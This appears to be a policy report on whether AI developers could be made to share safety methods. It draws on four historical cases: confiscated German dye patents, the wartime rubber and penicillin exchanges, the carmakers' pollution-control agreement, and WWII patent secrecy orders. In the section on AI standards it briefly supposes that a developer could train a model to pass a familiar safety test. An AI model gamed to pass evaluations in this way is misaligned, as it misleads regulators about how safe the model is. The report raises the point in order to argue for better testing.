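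The difference between the two changes is 5.23 patents a year. Some of this difference may reflect scientific breakthroughs or rising demand in particular fields, which would also have attracted foreign inventors. After adjusting for foreigners' patents in each field, the draft estimates the effect at 2.97 patents a year, or 28 per cent. That figure compares fields, whereas the published 30 per cent refers to firms.

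The draft's own estimate for firms was much higher, at 91 per cent. It fell to 35 per cent when Baten and colleagues counted patents only up to 1924, before the largest German chemical companies combined as IG Farben. For later years, they had to divide IG Farben's patents among its original members by their prewar shares. The size of the increase depends on such choices, but all of these estimates are positive.

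Some of the extra patents were probably worth little. German patent owners paid an annual fee that rose from 50 marks to 700 marks in the fifteenth year, so they had good reason to drop patents they did not value. Among patents that owners kept for at least five years, the increase was 17 per cent. Firms may have filed some of the others mainly to obstruct competitors. In azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German inventors' patents fell from about 29 a year to 24, at a time when German dye makers had more factories than they could use.

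Baten and colleagues attribute the overall increase to competition. Suppose a company without rivals earns $100,000 a year from a dye and could earn $120,000 from a better one. Inventing the better dye would add only $20,000, because it would replace profits the company already has. If new rivals cut the profit on the old dye to $30,000, and the better dye would still earn $120,000, inventing it would add $90,000. The threat of competition can therefore lead a company that has had no rivals to invent more.

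Some evidence supports this explanation. American patenting in the licensed fields increased, and the average number of German competitors without licensed patents active in each field rose from 2.29 before 1919 to 3.90 afterwards. The increase in patents also seemed to come mainly from fields where a few firms had dominated, but those estimates were imprecise, and even the largest could have arisen by chance.

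The act also let German firms recover. They lost their existing American patents but could soon obtain new ones, and by 1930 German inventors were receiving more US patents than in 1911. A company that had lost control of its old dyes could regain an advantage in the American market by inventing new ones. The incentive to do so would have been much weaker if the United States had confiscated the new patents too.

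### What a licence could not supply

The American increase took so long partly because the licences did not include the knowledge needed to make the products. In late 1919 American companies were making only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The company needed several years to produce indigo successfully, even though it had bought advice under a 1916 agreement with the British dye maker Levinstein, which had acquired a confiscated German factory in Britain.

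Patents could be useless even to a trained chemist. Moser and Voena, drawing on Steen's research, report that in 1923 Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cincophen from the confiscated German patents in tests for a court case and failed.

Some German firms had deliberately left essential details out of their patents. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process covered a way to make ammonia for fertilisers and explosives from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. They gave the apparatus, temperatures and pressures precisely, but did not give the details of the catalyst, which makes the reaction fast enough to be useful, or explain how to prepare it. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

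The Winthrop Chemical Company still could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, even though it had acquired Bayer's American production equipment along with its patents. Moser and Voena quote a history that calls the patents "marvels of obfuscation". Under the same wartime policy that gave Winthrop its patent rights, the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left knew how to run the machines.

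Du Pont eventually recruited chemists from German dye companies to obtain their experience directly. A larger group of scientists came after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from universities in 1933. Moser and Voena traced the careers of 62 dismissed chemists and found that 32 reached the United States. Baten and colleagues cite later research by Moser, Voena and Fabian Waldinger, which found that such émigrés substantially benefited American invention. They brought skills that no licence could transfer, but they came because of persecution, and American firms had already been learning for more than a decade by then.

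Spending cuts added to the delay caused by lack of know-how. Du Pont cut its dye research team from 565 people to 217 during the recession of 1920. A government that wants companies to master a difficult technique may have to help them pay to learn it as well as give them access to it. The programmes for synthetic rubber and penicillin in World War II organised the exchange of know-how directly.

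### How far the case carries over to AI

The owners of these patents were foreign enemies who could not lobby Congress effectively, and the government had little reason to care whether they would cooperate in the future. An American AI developer, by contrast, could challenge a seizure in court under the Fifth Amendment, and its rivals would need its engineers' help to use what they received. Taking patents from a foreign competitor, the obvious modern parallel, would achieve little against a company like DeepSeek, which appears to have no patents on its AI technology.

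The compulsion was also a single event that German firms had no strong reason to expect again. Baten and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing can promote invention if governments can credibly commit to using it only in exceptional emergencies. Companies that expect repeated seizures may invest less in research. Developers would expect a permanent duty to share AI safety methods to be enforced repeatedly, so the German increase cannot show how they would respond to it. Announcing the duty early would weaken developers' claims for compensation, but it would also give them time to cut spending on methods they will have to hand over.

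A bigger difference is that the German patents were already public, so American chemists could read them before they had permission to use them. Many important AI techniques are secret, so a government would first have to compel developers to disclose them. BASF's missing catalyst suggests that officials should test whether an outside engineer can reproduce the method from what the developer hands over.

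AI developers might learn faster than the dye makers did, because working code contains much more of the necessary detail than a chemical patent and engineers can copy it exactly. But a delay of six to nine years would defeat the purpose. At the pace of progress between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about 500-fold in six years. A safety method that took that long to spread would reach companies whose models were by then very different.

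The American success is a reason for caution about forcing developers to share capability advances. The licences helped firms that had been far behind to become inventors themselves, and by the 1930s the American chemical industry was an important source of new knowledge. A government that compelled such sharing could not easily take back the skills competitors had gained.

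## Synthetic rubber and penicillin: sharing know-how in World War II

During the Second World War, the American government got competing companies to tell one another how they made synthetic rubber and penicillin. This went well beyond permission to use patents. American dye makers had received that permission after the First World War but still struggled for years. Both synthetic rubber and penicillin reached the armed forces in large quantities. The rubber programme continued for ten years after the war, long enough for economists to ask whether companies stop making discoveries when they must share them.

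### The rubber agreements

In 1939 the United States used 53 per cent of the world's natural rubber, according to *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* (Streb, 2003). Most of it came from South-East Asia. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost the whole supply (Field, 2023, *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*).

The best available substitute for natural rubber in tyres was Buna S, which the German company I.G. Farben had developed in 1929 from two chemicals, butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey had obtained the American rights through a research partnership with I.G. Farben. Sources disagree about how much know-how came with those rights. In a wartime document that the Mazal Library reproduces, I.G. Farben's staff insisted that they had never given the Americans technical information on Buna, though they had good reason to play down any help to an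 enemy. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a US Senate subcommittee, records that German experts visited in 1938 and 1939 with tyre-test data and techniques for mixing the rubber.

On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard and the four largest American tyre makers (Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber) pooled their patent rights in the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. Time reported in 1942 that they did so largely because of "nudges" from the Justice Department. They also agreed to exchange technical information, and PSLC, an educational website about polymers, calls this the first time so many American companies had agreed to share trade secrets. More agreements followed in 1942, with terms that varied by product.

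| Product | Who shared | Patents | Technical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buna S | Standard, the four tyre makers and, later, other plant operators | Free to companies that offered their own in return | A committee of the five original companies; Rubber Reserve could pass information to other operators |
| Rubber mixes for tyres | The four tyre makers | Free | A technical committee |
| Butadiene and styrene | Oil and chemical companies | Rubber Reserve paid an eighth of a cent per pound, which the companies divided | Mostly on request, through one technical adviser |
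| Butyl, another synthetic rubber | Standard | Free during the war, then 3 to 5 per cent of sales | From Standard to its licensees, for a reasonable payment |

The pool also covered later improvements. The government and its contractors could freely use any invention that came out of government-funded research. Companies also had to contribute inventions they had paid for themselves, up to a cut-off date. Congress ended the Buna S agreement in 1946, but by 1949 the companies running the Buna S plants had signed research contracts that gave the government free use of anything they discovered about general-purpose synthetic rubber, even if they had used their own money.

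The government owned the plants. Streb reports that it financed 15 Buna S plants, leased them to seven companies for a dollar a year each and reimbursed the companies' production costs. Hucks (1947), writing from the Office of Rubber Reserve, reports that in May 1941 the government ordered capacity for 40,000 long tons of synthetic rubber a year, and that by the middle of 1942 it was planning for 805,000.

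| Year | US output of Buna S (metric tons) | Output as a share of US rubber consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 231 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1942 | 3,781 | 0.6% |
| 1943 | 185,175 | 23.4% |
| 1944 | 680,992 | 69.7% |
| 1945 | 730,914 | 69.2% |

In 1943 the plants made only about 40 per cent of the 450,000 tons of Buna S that a presidential committee had called for. The committee had expected the war's greatest demand for rubber that year. Solo thinks the United States escaped serious consequences only because the Allies postponed the invasion of France until 1944.

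Sharing explains only part of the growth. Solo accepts that the agreements let new operators take over complicated plants without long negotiations over patents. But in July 1942 the finished Goodyear and Goodrich plants could run at only 10 per cent of capacity because they had too little butadiene. The factories meant to make butadiene from oil competed with the aviation fuel programme for equipment, workers and raw materials. Better communication between companies would not have removed these shortages. Plants that made butadiene from grain alcohol, a simpler and better-tested process, supplied more than four fifths of it in 1943.

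Butyl did even worse. Standard had invented it and knew more about it than anyone, yet the plants made 1,373 tons in 1943 against a target of 60,000. Standard had to redesign the process and did not settle on a working version until June 1944. An exchange of know-how can only spread what somebody already knows. Germany had been mass-producing Buna S since 1939, but in 1943 nobody knew how to make butyl on a large scale.

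### Solo's criticism

Solo, an economist, argued that the agreements discouraged companies from inventing and even from using one another's inventions. He first published the argument in 1954, in *Research and Development in the Synthetic Rubber Industry*, while the programme was still running.

The butadiene royalty illustrates the problem. At an eighth of a cent per pound, a company making 100 million pounds a year would receive $125,000. If it used only its own patented process, it kept the whole sum. If it switched to a rival's better process, the rival could claim part of the royalty, while the savings went to the government, which was reimbursing the company's costs. A company that invented a better process gained nothing either, because the royalty stayed the same.

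The exchange of information worked well enough among the few large companies that sat on a committee together, but newcomers fared badly. To get data on butadiene or styrene, a company generally had to know that another company had it and then justify the request to the technical adviser. One man held this post for all the agreements, while also mediating patent disputes and working part-time as a director of a research institute in Pittsburgh.

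Solo's main evidence comes from the years after the war. By mid-1952 the government had spent $40.9 million on rubber research, of which companies received $24.4 million and universities most of the rest. Yet both of the programme's celebrated advances began with companies that had no government research contract at the time.

The first was cold rubber, which is Buna S made at a lower temperature so that it wears better. Goodrich held nine patents on such a process before the war and put them all into the pool. Its researchers told Solo that they did not pursue the idea afterwards because their contract would have prevented them from profiting from it. Phillips Petroleum, which hoped to buy rubber plants from the government, developed the process instead.

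The second was oil-extended rubber. Emmett Pfau, a chemist at Goodrich, found that mixing cheap oil into an especially tough form of Buna S made a better tyre tread and cut the cost of materials by perhaps 20 per cent. Goodrich's managers were not interested, so Pfau took the idea to General Tire. General Tire would have had to reveal any process it used in the government plant it ran, so it developed the product with a Canadian manufacturer, Polymer Corporation. The government later gave both Phillips and General Tire research contracts, and Solo found no important invention from either after that.

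A third discovery suggests that companies sometimes hid their work. The main goal of the government's research programme was a full replacement for natural rubber, which heavy truck and aircraft tyres still required. The government sold its plants in 1955. Within about six months, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone, which had all taken part in the programme, each announced that they had made such a replacement. The Justice Department sued Goodrich, arguing that Goodrich's contract entitled the government to the invention.

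### What later historians made of it

Later writers have mostly accepted Solo's verdict on invention. In *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, first published in 1989, Morris (2017) concludes that the cooperative research ultimately failed. Morris finds that government programmes of this kind are much better at improving existing products than at creating new ones, and that strong competition does more for innovation.

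Streb reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the American companies with I.G. Farben, which kept its patents and had no domestic rivals in synthetic rubber. By the end of the war, its laboratories had worked out methods for making both cold and oil-extended rubber. American investigators brought these methods to the United States, where companies soon turned them into products. Streb infers that the American companies were able to do such work but had held back until they could profit from it.

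The German results also complicate Solo's story, because Phillips had started from reports on them that the American government had circulated to the whole industry. Phillips therefore benefited from shared knowledge as well as from the freedom to keep what it added.

Other things besides sharing could also have weakened the incentive to invent. The companies ran plants they did not own, received a fixed fee and had their costs reimbursed, and many expected cheap natural rubber to return. Streb estimates that if all the butadiene had come from oil from the start, the cost of American Buna S would have fallen by only 3 per cent between 1943 and 1949. At I.G. Farben's main plant, costs fell by 36 per cent in about five years. Streb attributes the difference to how each government paid for rubber, since I.G. Farben sold at fixed prices and could keep what it saved. He also acknowledges that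 nobody has established how far forced labour, including that of concentration camp prisoners, reduced German costs.

Polymer Corporation is a useful test case because its licence to make butyl required it to exchange patents and technical information with Standard, but it also had customers to lose. When butyl inner tubes cracked in the Canadian winter, Polymer asked Standard for help, got no ready answer and solved the problem itself. This is only one case, and Standard claimed to have found a solution too, but the episode suggests that a duty to share does not stop a company from fixing a fault that is costing it sales.

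Historians disagree more about why the companies raised production so quickly when they had so little money at stake. Morris and others credit wartime patriotism. Streb suspects that managers and workers also wanted their plant to be among those that stayed open after the war. Either motive could make people work hard at production without giving their employer a reason to invest in risky research.

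### The penicillin exchange

Researchers at Oxford University had shown that penicillin could cure infections, but they could not make useful amounts of it. After they began working with the American company Merck, treating a single patient used half of all the penicillin they had produced, according to the National WWII Museum's *Medical Innovations*. Three months later they had enough for ten patients.

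Two members of the Oxford team, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, had brought their knowledge to the United States in the summer of 1941. They worked with a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose staff were experts in fermentation. The Oxford team had grown the mould on the surface of a liquid, but the Peoria researchers grew it throughout the liquid, which allowed manufacturers to use deep tanks. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a medical review, lists two other improvements: a species of mould that yielded more penicillin, and corn steep liquor, a by-product of corn processing that fed the mould well.

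Because a public laboratory had done this work, no drug company had to give up a lead for the others to start. In December 1941, just after Pearl Harbor, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer, Lederle and Abbott committed to mass production based on the government's research, as NDHI's *Medical Innovation* recounts. The companies had reason to hesitate, because they expected chemists to find a way of making penicillin without mould, which could have made a new fermentation plant worthless. Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021) notes that this method did not arrive until after the war.

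The War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, took charge of penicillin production in 1943. It considered 175 companies, chose 21, and gave them priority for scarce construction materials. Membership was valuable because a company outside the group would have struggled to build a plant. *Alexander Fleming*, a medical history article, credits an unprecedented free exchange of technical information with speeding up manufacture. By 1943 there was enough penicillin for military use, and the board was planning to supply all Allied troops in time for the invasion of France.

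Competitors that exchange production methods risk prosecution for acting as a cartel. *Production of Penicillin*, a letter to a medical journal, explains that the government and the companies set aside antitrust law, patents and commercial interests so that they could share know-how. In the rubber programme, the Justice Department had encouraged the pool but also worried about who controlled it. Thurman Arnold, the department's antitrust chief, warned in July 1942 that officials with ties to Standard and its partners were rejecting outsiders' processes. Solo found no conspiracy, but he found that engineers disagreed strictly along company lines. None of Standard's engineers, for example, favoured the process of its competitor Houdry.

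Wartime conditions make it hard to measure how much the penicillin exchange itself achieved. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes how Dutch researchers developed penicillin independently during the war and brought it to market in 1946. They worked without the American exchange, but also under German occupation and with far fewer resources than the American government had.

### How the know-how moved

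In both programmes, people passed on much of the knowledge in person. Florey and Heatley crossed the Atlantic to explain what they had learned, and German engineers had done the same for rubber before the war. Streb found that many small improvements in the Buna S plants depended on particular employees. Other plants could not copy these improvements without practical instruction from those employees, so a company could submit every report the agreement required and still keep an advantage.

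Common measurements helped companies that adopted a rival's method tell whether their own version worked as well. The government built laboratories in Akron, Ohio, for a little over $2 million and paid the local university to test rubber there. By mid-1952, running the testing laboratory had cost $7.6 million, nearly a fifth of the programme's research spending.

Public money made it cheap for companies to cooperate. A rubber company that helped a competitor did not lose sales, because the government was buying both companies' output, and the company did not have to pay for its engineers' time. These arrangements removed the usual reasons to refuse, but also most of the reward for outperforming competitors.

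The evidence therefore suggests that sharing works well for spreading existing methods but much less well for obtaining new ones, especially if companies must also share everything they invent in future. The penicillin exchange avoided some of this problem because it did not cover the next generation of drugs. Because penicillin itself was not patented, competition after the war was fierce and profits were slim. But Pfizer and American Cyanamid could still profit from newer antibiotics, which they patented and which worked against more kinds of bacteria.

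A government could apply the same division to AI. It could require developers to share a safety method that already works, such as a tested filter for requests about dangerous viruses, and let them keep later improvements or charge for them. Other developers would then get those improvements more slowly, which matters if attackers learn to defeat the original filter within months. Polymer's experience is somewhat reassuring about methods that also protect a developer's own customers, since the developer would have reason to keep improving them anyway.

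An AI exchange would also need more staff than the rubber programme assigned to its exchange. One part-time adviser could not tell newcomers what to ask for, and company engineers could not judge rival processes impartially. An AI agency would need its own engineers to find the useful methods and a laboratory to test each recipient's version against the original. It would also have to pay developers for the time they spent teaching competitors because, unlike Rubber Reserve, it would not be buying everything the developers made.

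## Car pollution controls and the carmakers' sharing agreement

In 1955 the American carmakers agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay pollution controls. Nobody had compelled them to share, though the federal government had encouraged them to work together. Pollution controls protect everyone who breathes the air, but the carmaker or the buyer has to pay for them. Many AI safety methods also protect people other than those who pay for them, so the case helps show what free sharing does when customers won't pay for safety. By contrast, the government paid for everything the rubber companies made.

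### The agreement of 1955

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered that petrol vapour, ozone and nitrogen oxides turned into smog under ultraviolet light. The carmakers, who had until then denied that cars contributed to air pollution, now accepted that they did. They handed the problem to the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built 99 per cent of American cars, trucks and buses.

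A confidential Justice Department memorandum, which Congressman Phillip Burton published in the Congressional Record (1971), describes what followed. It was written to recommend criminal charges, so it presents the prosecutors' side, but it quotes the companies' own papers at length. A research manager at General Motors wrote that the company could not justify exhaust controls "on a business basis" and could hope for a return only if a law required them. A Los Angeles County official testified that a senior figure at one carmaker had asked whether a control device would sell more cars, and lost interest when told it would not.

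Under the agreement, each company gave the others a free licence to every pollution-control patent it owned or later acquired. The agreement initially ran for five years, and the companies extended it in 1960 and 1965. If one of them bought an outsider's patent for more than $300, any other company that wanted to use it had to pay a fair share of the price. Four companies that wanted a $60,000 patent might pay $15,000 each. If a company instead agreed to pay an outsider a royalty, the others could get a licence at the same rate. According to the memorandum, an outside inventor in effect faced a single buyer and could not get a better price by getting Ford and General Motors to bid against each other.

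The companies also promised to exchange technical data. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal court ruling on later lawsuits, adds that they agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. This went well beyond sharing, because any one company could stop the others from doing either.

The carmakers had a reasonable argument for cooperating. James Zeder, a vice-president of Chrysler, said in 1955 that companies could solve a problem of public interest faster by sharing knowledge and dividing the work. But the association's minutes from the same month record the engineers' view that no company should gain a competitive advantage by solving the pollution problem. One member of the patent committee asked whether strict competition might achieve more. The committee chose joint action, partly for public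 relations.

### The complaint and the denial

The government sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their association in January 1969. It charged them with agreeing not to compete in developing, making and installing pollution controls, or in buying patents on them.

Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the complaint focused on the "blow-by" device, which feeds unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and it cost the buyer only $5 to $10. All American cars had it from the 1963 models onwards, but the government alleged that the companies could have installed it a year earlier and had agreed to wait. States and cities that later sued alleged longer delays. According to Real, they claimed that the carmakers could have fitted crankcase ventilation from the 1960 model year, three years before they did so nationwide,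 and that a more complete version of the control was delayed by seven years.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted. The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), from a suit by fifteen states, reproduces what the companies' lawyers said in court that April. Chrysler's lawyer called the private cases "utterly without merit either factually or legally". General Motors' lawyer said the company had settled with the government to free its experts from litigation, and had admitted nothing.

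Neither the government's case nor the states' suits led to a trial of the facts. Judge Real dismissed the states' suits in 1973 because they used antitrust law, which protects competition, to attack a public nuisance. For the ruling, he assumed that the carmakers had made some agreement to delay installing pollution controls, but he held that exchanging licences was not illegal in itself.

The companies' papers leave little doubt that they were reluctant to install controls, but do not show how much of the delay resulted from the free licences. The companies could have agreed to hold devices back without sharing patents, and buyers' indifference would have slowed them anyway. The arrangement also did not stop all invention. General Motors developed the blow-by device, and each company later claimed major contributions. In 1954, while the lawyers were still studying the plan, a Ford engineer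 suggested that "it would not hurt for us to be competitively prepared".

### The consent decree

The parties settled by consent decree in October 1969. Attorney General John Mitchell said that a trial might have taken ten years and delayed the government's efforts to get the companies working on controls. The decree gave each carmaker 120 days to withdraw from the 1955 agreement. It banned agreements to delay controls, share future patents, exchange confidential development work or jointly value outsiders' patents. It also barred the companies from making joint statements to regulators about whether they could meet a standard, unless the agency had authorised one.

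The carmakers could still exchange basic research and information about testing. The decree made them compete for new inventions, but it also required them to give anyone who asked a free licence to the patents that the old agreement already covered.

By 1973 the states' own lawyers said the carmakers were "competing like crazy". This was not all due to the decree, because Congress had also passed a much stricter law by then. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) relaxed the decree's terms. It allowed joint research, required companies to file with the Justice Department any new agreement to share future patents, and set the decree to expire after five years.

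### Why each company preferred not to be first

California's early rules gave carmakers a reason to delay developing pollution controls. Under a 1960 law, the state would require a control only after approving at least two workable devices. A Du Pont scientist who visited Detroit that January reported that the carmakers had promised to fit devices one year after California designated them. A company that invented a good control would therefore bring a new expense on itself.

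Suppose four carmakers each sell a million cars a year and earn $200 on each car. A pollution control costs $10 million to develop and $20 per car to fit, and buyers won't pay extra for it. Once a control exists, the state makes every company fit one. The table shows how each company's profit would change in the first year.

| What happens | Firm A | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invents a control, and the rule waits until somebody does | No change | No change |
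| Firm A invents a control and must share it free | −$30 million | −$20 million |
| Firm A invents a control and charges rivals $10 per car | No change | −$30 million |
| Nobody invents a control, and a fixed standard stops all sales | −$200 million | −$200 million |

If Firm A must share its invention for free, it loses $30 million if it invents and nothing if every firm waits. If it expects a rival to succeed, it saves the $10 million development cost by leaving the work to that rival. With royalties, Firm A would collect $30 million a year from the other three firms, so it would break even in the first year and gain $10 million in each later year.

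Now suppose the government sets an emissions limit and, after a certain date, bans the sale of any car that exceeds it. If nobody invents a control, each company loses its entire $200 million profit. Firm A would rather lose $30 million, even if it has to give the invention away. It could wait for a rival to do the work, but waiting costs $20 million if a rival succeeds and $200 million if nobody does. If Firm A is confident it could succeed, it should do the work whenever it sees more than a 1 in 18 chance that all its rivals will fail.

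This works only if the companies believe the threat. A government may well postpone the limit if all four fail together, and companies that expect a postponement again have no reason to invent. The decree's restriction on joint statements addressed this problem, because a company that tells regulators a limit is impossible takes a risk if a competitor may tell them the opposite.

An outside inventor has a stronger incentive, because it has no cars to fit with the device. In the example, it could collect $40 million a year from the four carmakers. Outsiders, including the chemical company W. R. Grace, developed exhaust controls in the 1960s. According to Time, the government alleged that carmakers had called new exhaust controls for all 1966 models "technologically impossible" and then introduced them only because outsiders had produced similar devices. But the carmakers rejected the systems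 from Grace and American Machine & Foundry and used two of their own. The Justice Department complained in its memorandum that such refusals discouraged independent companies that had spent millions of dollars on research.

### The Clean Air Act and its patent licence

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress set fixed limits that required cuts of about 90 per cent in carbon monoxide and unburned fuel emissions starting with 1975 models, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides starting with 1976 models. No carmaker could yet meet these limits in ordinary production. An essay on the act from the research organisation Equitable Growth (2016) describes it as "technology-forcing" regulation, meaning it aimed to make industry develop new solutions.

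The carmakers fought the deadlines. Muskie (1973), the act's chief sponsor, told the Senate in *The 1970 Clean Air Act* that the industry was running a national campaign to change the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Congress postponed the limits several times, and the strictest took effect only around 1980. The companies were partly right to doubt that the deadlines would be enforced, but they could not count on a delay.

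The act also dealt with the possibility that one company would patent the only way to comply and refuse to license it. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory licensing* (2018) sets out a compulsory licence for patents needed to meet the act's limits on new cars, new industrial plants or hazardous air pollutants. All of these conditions must hold:

- The patented invention is in public or commercial use, or its owner intends it for such use, and a licence is not otherwise reasonably available.
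- A company needs the patent to comply, and has no reasonable alternative.
- The lack of a licence may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

The EPA must apply to the attorney general, who decides whether the conditions hold and can then certify the case to a federal district court. After a hearing, the court may order the owner to grant a licence on "reasonable terms". The law does not set a royalty rate, so the court decides what the owner receives.

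The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994) lets a company that must comply petition the EPA to start the mandatory licensing process. In the text reproduced by J. J. Keller (2022), a publisher of compliance guides, each application can cover only one patent, so a carmaker that needed five patents would have to file five applications. The company must also show that it has already made reasonable efforts to get a licence on similar terms.

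No court appears to have ordered a licence under this provision. The conditions may explain why, since carmakers can usually meet an emissions limit in more than one way. The provision may also have encouraged patent owners to negotiate, but the apparent lack of orders doesn't show whether it did. Like other compulsory licences, one ordered under this provision would cover patents but not know-how.

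### The catalytic converter

The main solution was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over a thin coating of metals such as platinum. The first widely used converters, on 1975 models, turned carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. The later three-way converter also broke down nitrogen oxides. Catalyst makers led the development of the converter's core technology, although carmakers had also invested heavily in converters. The emission limits gave these suppliers a large market, and a supplier profits by selling to every carmaker, so the technology could spread without a duty to share it.

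Converters also needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalyst. The carmakers therefore could not have used converters to meet the standard unless the fuel industry changed too. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* records that from 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for new cars with converters.

Historians give regulation much of the credit for cleaner cars. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the engineers' professional society, argued in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that government had to shape the market. Johnson adds that engineers, who had concentrated on capturing the exhaust, also began to rethink how fuel burned in the engine. Resilience's *How California's war on smog...* (2026) reports that cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, and credits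 the converter and California's early use of its power to set stricter standards than the rest of the country.

Standards beyond existing technology can also fail. In 1990 California required carmakers to start selling zero-emission cars, but had to scale back the rule when the companies could not build them at a reasonable price.

### Standards for AI safety methods

A duty to share AI safety methods would work badly alongside a rule that requires only safeguards that already exist. A developer that invented a better filter for dangerous requests would have to give it to competitors and would also be required to use it. A fixed standard would avoid this. For example, it could require every model on sale after a certain date to refuse nearly all requests for help with dangerous viruses in an independent test.

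Such a test would be harder to design than a limit in grams per mile. Volkswagen evaded even the car limits for years, with software that reduced pollution only when it detected an emissions test. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass a familiar test, and attackers would look for requests the test didn't cover, so regulators would need to keep changing the questions.

Following the model of the carmakers' decree, AI developers could share test methods and basic research but tell the regulator separately what they can achieve and when. The first to meet the standard could charge the others for its method, and if it refused to deal, a court could order it to license the method. Unlike the Clean Air Act's licence, this one would have to cover trade secrets and some of the engineers' time.

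## Patent secrecy orders in World War II

The US Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders between July 1940 and the end of World War II, requiring inventors to keep their work secret from almost everyone. Some orders covered synthetic rubber and penicillin, even as the government was getting makers of both to exchange what they knew. The office cancelled most of the orders on a single day in November 1945. This abrupt end later allowed an economist to estimate how much the secrecy had held back invention and whether the secrets had stayed out of print.

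### How an invention became secret

Congress first allowed secrecy orders in October 1917, but only while the country was at war. A law of 1 July 1940, passed soon after the fall of France, removed that condition. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the commissioner of patents could withhold a patent and keep the invention secret for as long as the national interest seemed to require. This power applied to inventions whose disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". The law was due to lapse after two years, but in 1942 Congress extended it for the rest of the war.

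Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reconstructs the procedure from the agencies' own records:

1. The head of one of the Patent Office's 65 technical divisions read each application and forwarded it if the invention seemed to bear on national defence.
2. Specialists from four agencies could review it. These were the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research contracts.
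3. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order and held back the patent.
4. The applicant received a standard letter, which offered no means of appeal.

The office began with patents that were ready to issue, then worked through pending applications and new ones. A reviewer at the War Production Board described asking whether an invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy. Reviewers let most inventions through, ordering secrecy for about 25 per cent of the applications they examined in 1941 and about 40 per cent in 1945.

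A patent application can reveal far more than the product does. During the war the Navy used a copper-based hull paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months instead of docking about every six. The Navy's patent counsel told Congress in 1950 that nobody could analyse a barrel of the paint and copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application for it "is a book which tells the complete story". Not every application was so complete, as American chemists had found when they tried to use BASF's patents on making ammonia.

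At first, an inventor who broke a secrecy order risked losing only the patent. In August 1941 Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It also barred Americans from seeking foreign patents on their inventions without permission, whether or not they had received an order. National Cash Register risked losing its rights to an invention in Britain, an ally, because its American secrecy order forbade it to pursue the application it needed to keep them.

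The U.S. Patent Office's *Secrecy Order* on a cipher machine invented by the Army cryptologists William Friedman and Frank Rowlett shows how much an order covered. It barred the two men from describing the machine to anyone who did not already know about it, including their own employees, and required them to warn anyone they had already told. An attached permit made an exception for the war effort, allowing them to inform the officials concerned and the smallest necessary number of trusted people helping to develop, make or use the machine for the government. An inventor could therefore continue government work under such an order but could not sell the invention to the public.

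### Payment and release

The letter suggested that the inventor offer the invention to the government. Under the 1940 law, inventors could claim compensation only if they had made that offer, the government used the invention, and a patent was eventually granted.

Even inventors with a good claim could wait decades for compensation. The House Committee on Government Operations describes two radar inventions that were under secrecy orders from 1941 to 1945 but did not receive patents until 1957 and 1958. International Telephone and Telegraph settled its claim in 1961 for $1 million, plus up to $2.9 million in licence fees over the next twelve years. General Electric settled in 1977 for $1.275 million, including a licence for future use. Both companies were paid because the government had used their inventions. The committee concluded that claimants with enough money and persistence could eventually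 collect, but a small firm may not have the money to pursue a claim for that long.

Lifting an order was harder than imposing one. Any single agency could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to release it, and the process took two to six months. One official wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". Gross found 4,837 secrecy orders in OSRD's files, which record only 311 as lifted individually. The War Production Board was more willing to release inventions. It reviewed its 1,700 secret applications in 1944, and nearly all of them had been released from secrecy by September 1945.

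On 30 August 1945 a new commissioner of patents, Casper Ooms, cancelled all the remaining orders with effect from 30 November. The agencies had until then to list exceptions. Fewer than 800 orders were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions from the Manhattan Project. The power to issue new orders lasted until a peacetime statute replaced it. In June 1947 Friedman, who had just received a secrecy order on an application from 1944, again offered an invention to the secretary of war (Friedman 1947).

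### Which inventions became secret

The Army's records list 11,182 secrecy orders up to 14 June 1945, about one for every 25 patent applications during the war, but the orders were concentrated in a few fields. The table leaves out nuclear technology and covers only applications that later became patents.

| Field | Share ordered secret, 1939–45 | Highest share in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 45% | 71% |
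| Radar | 38% | 61% |
| Sound-wave devices | 30% | 56% |
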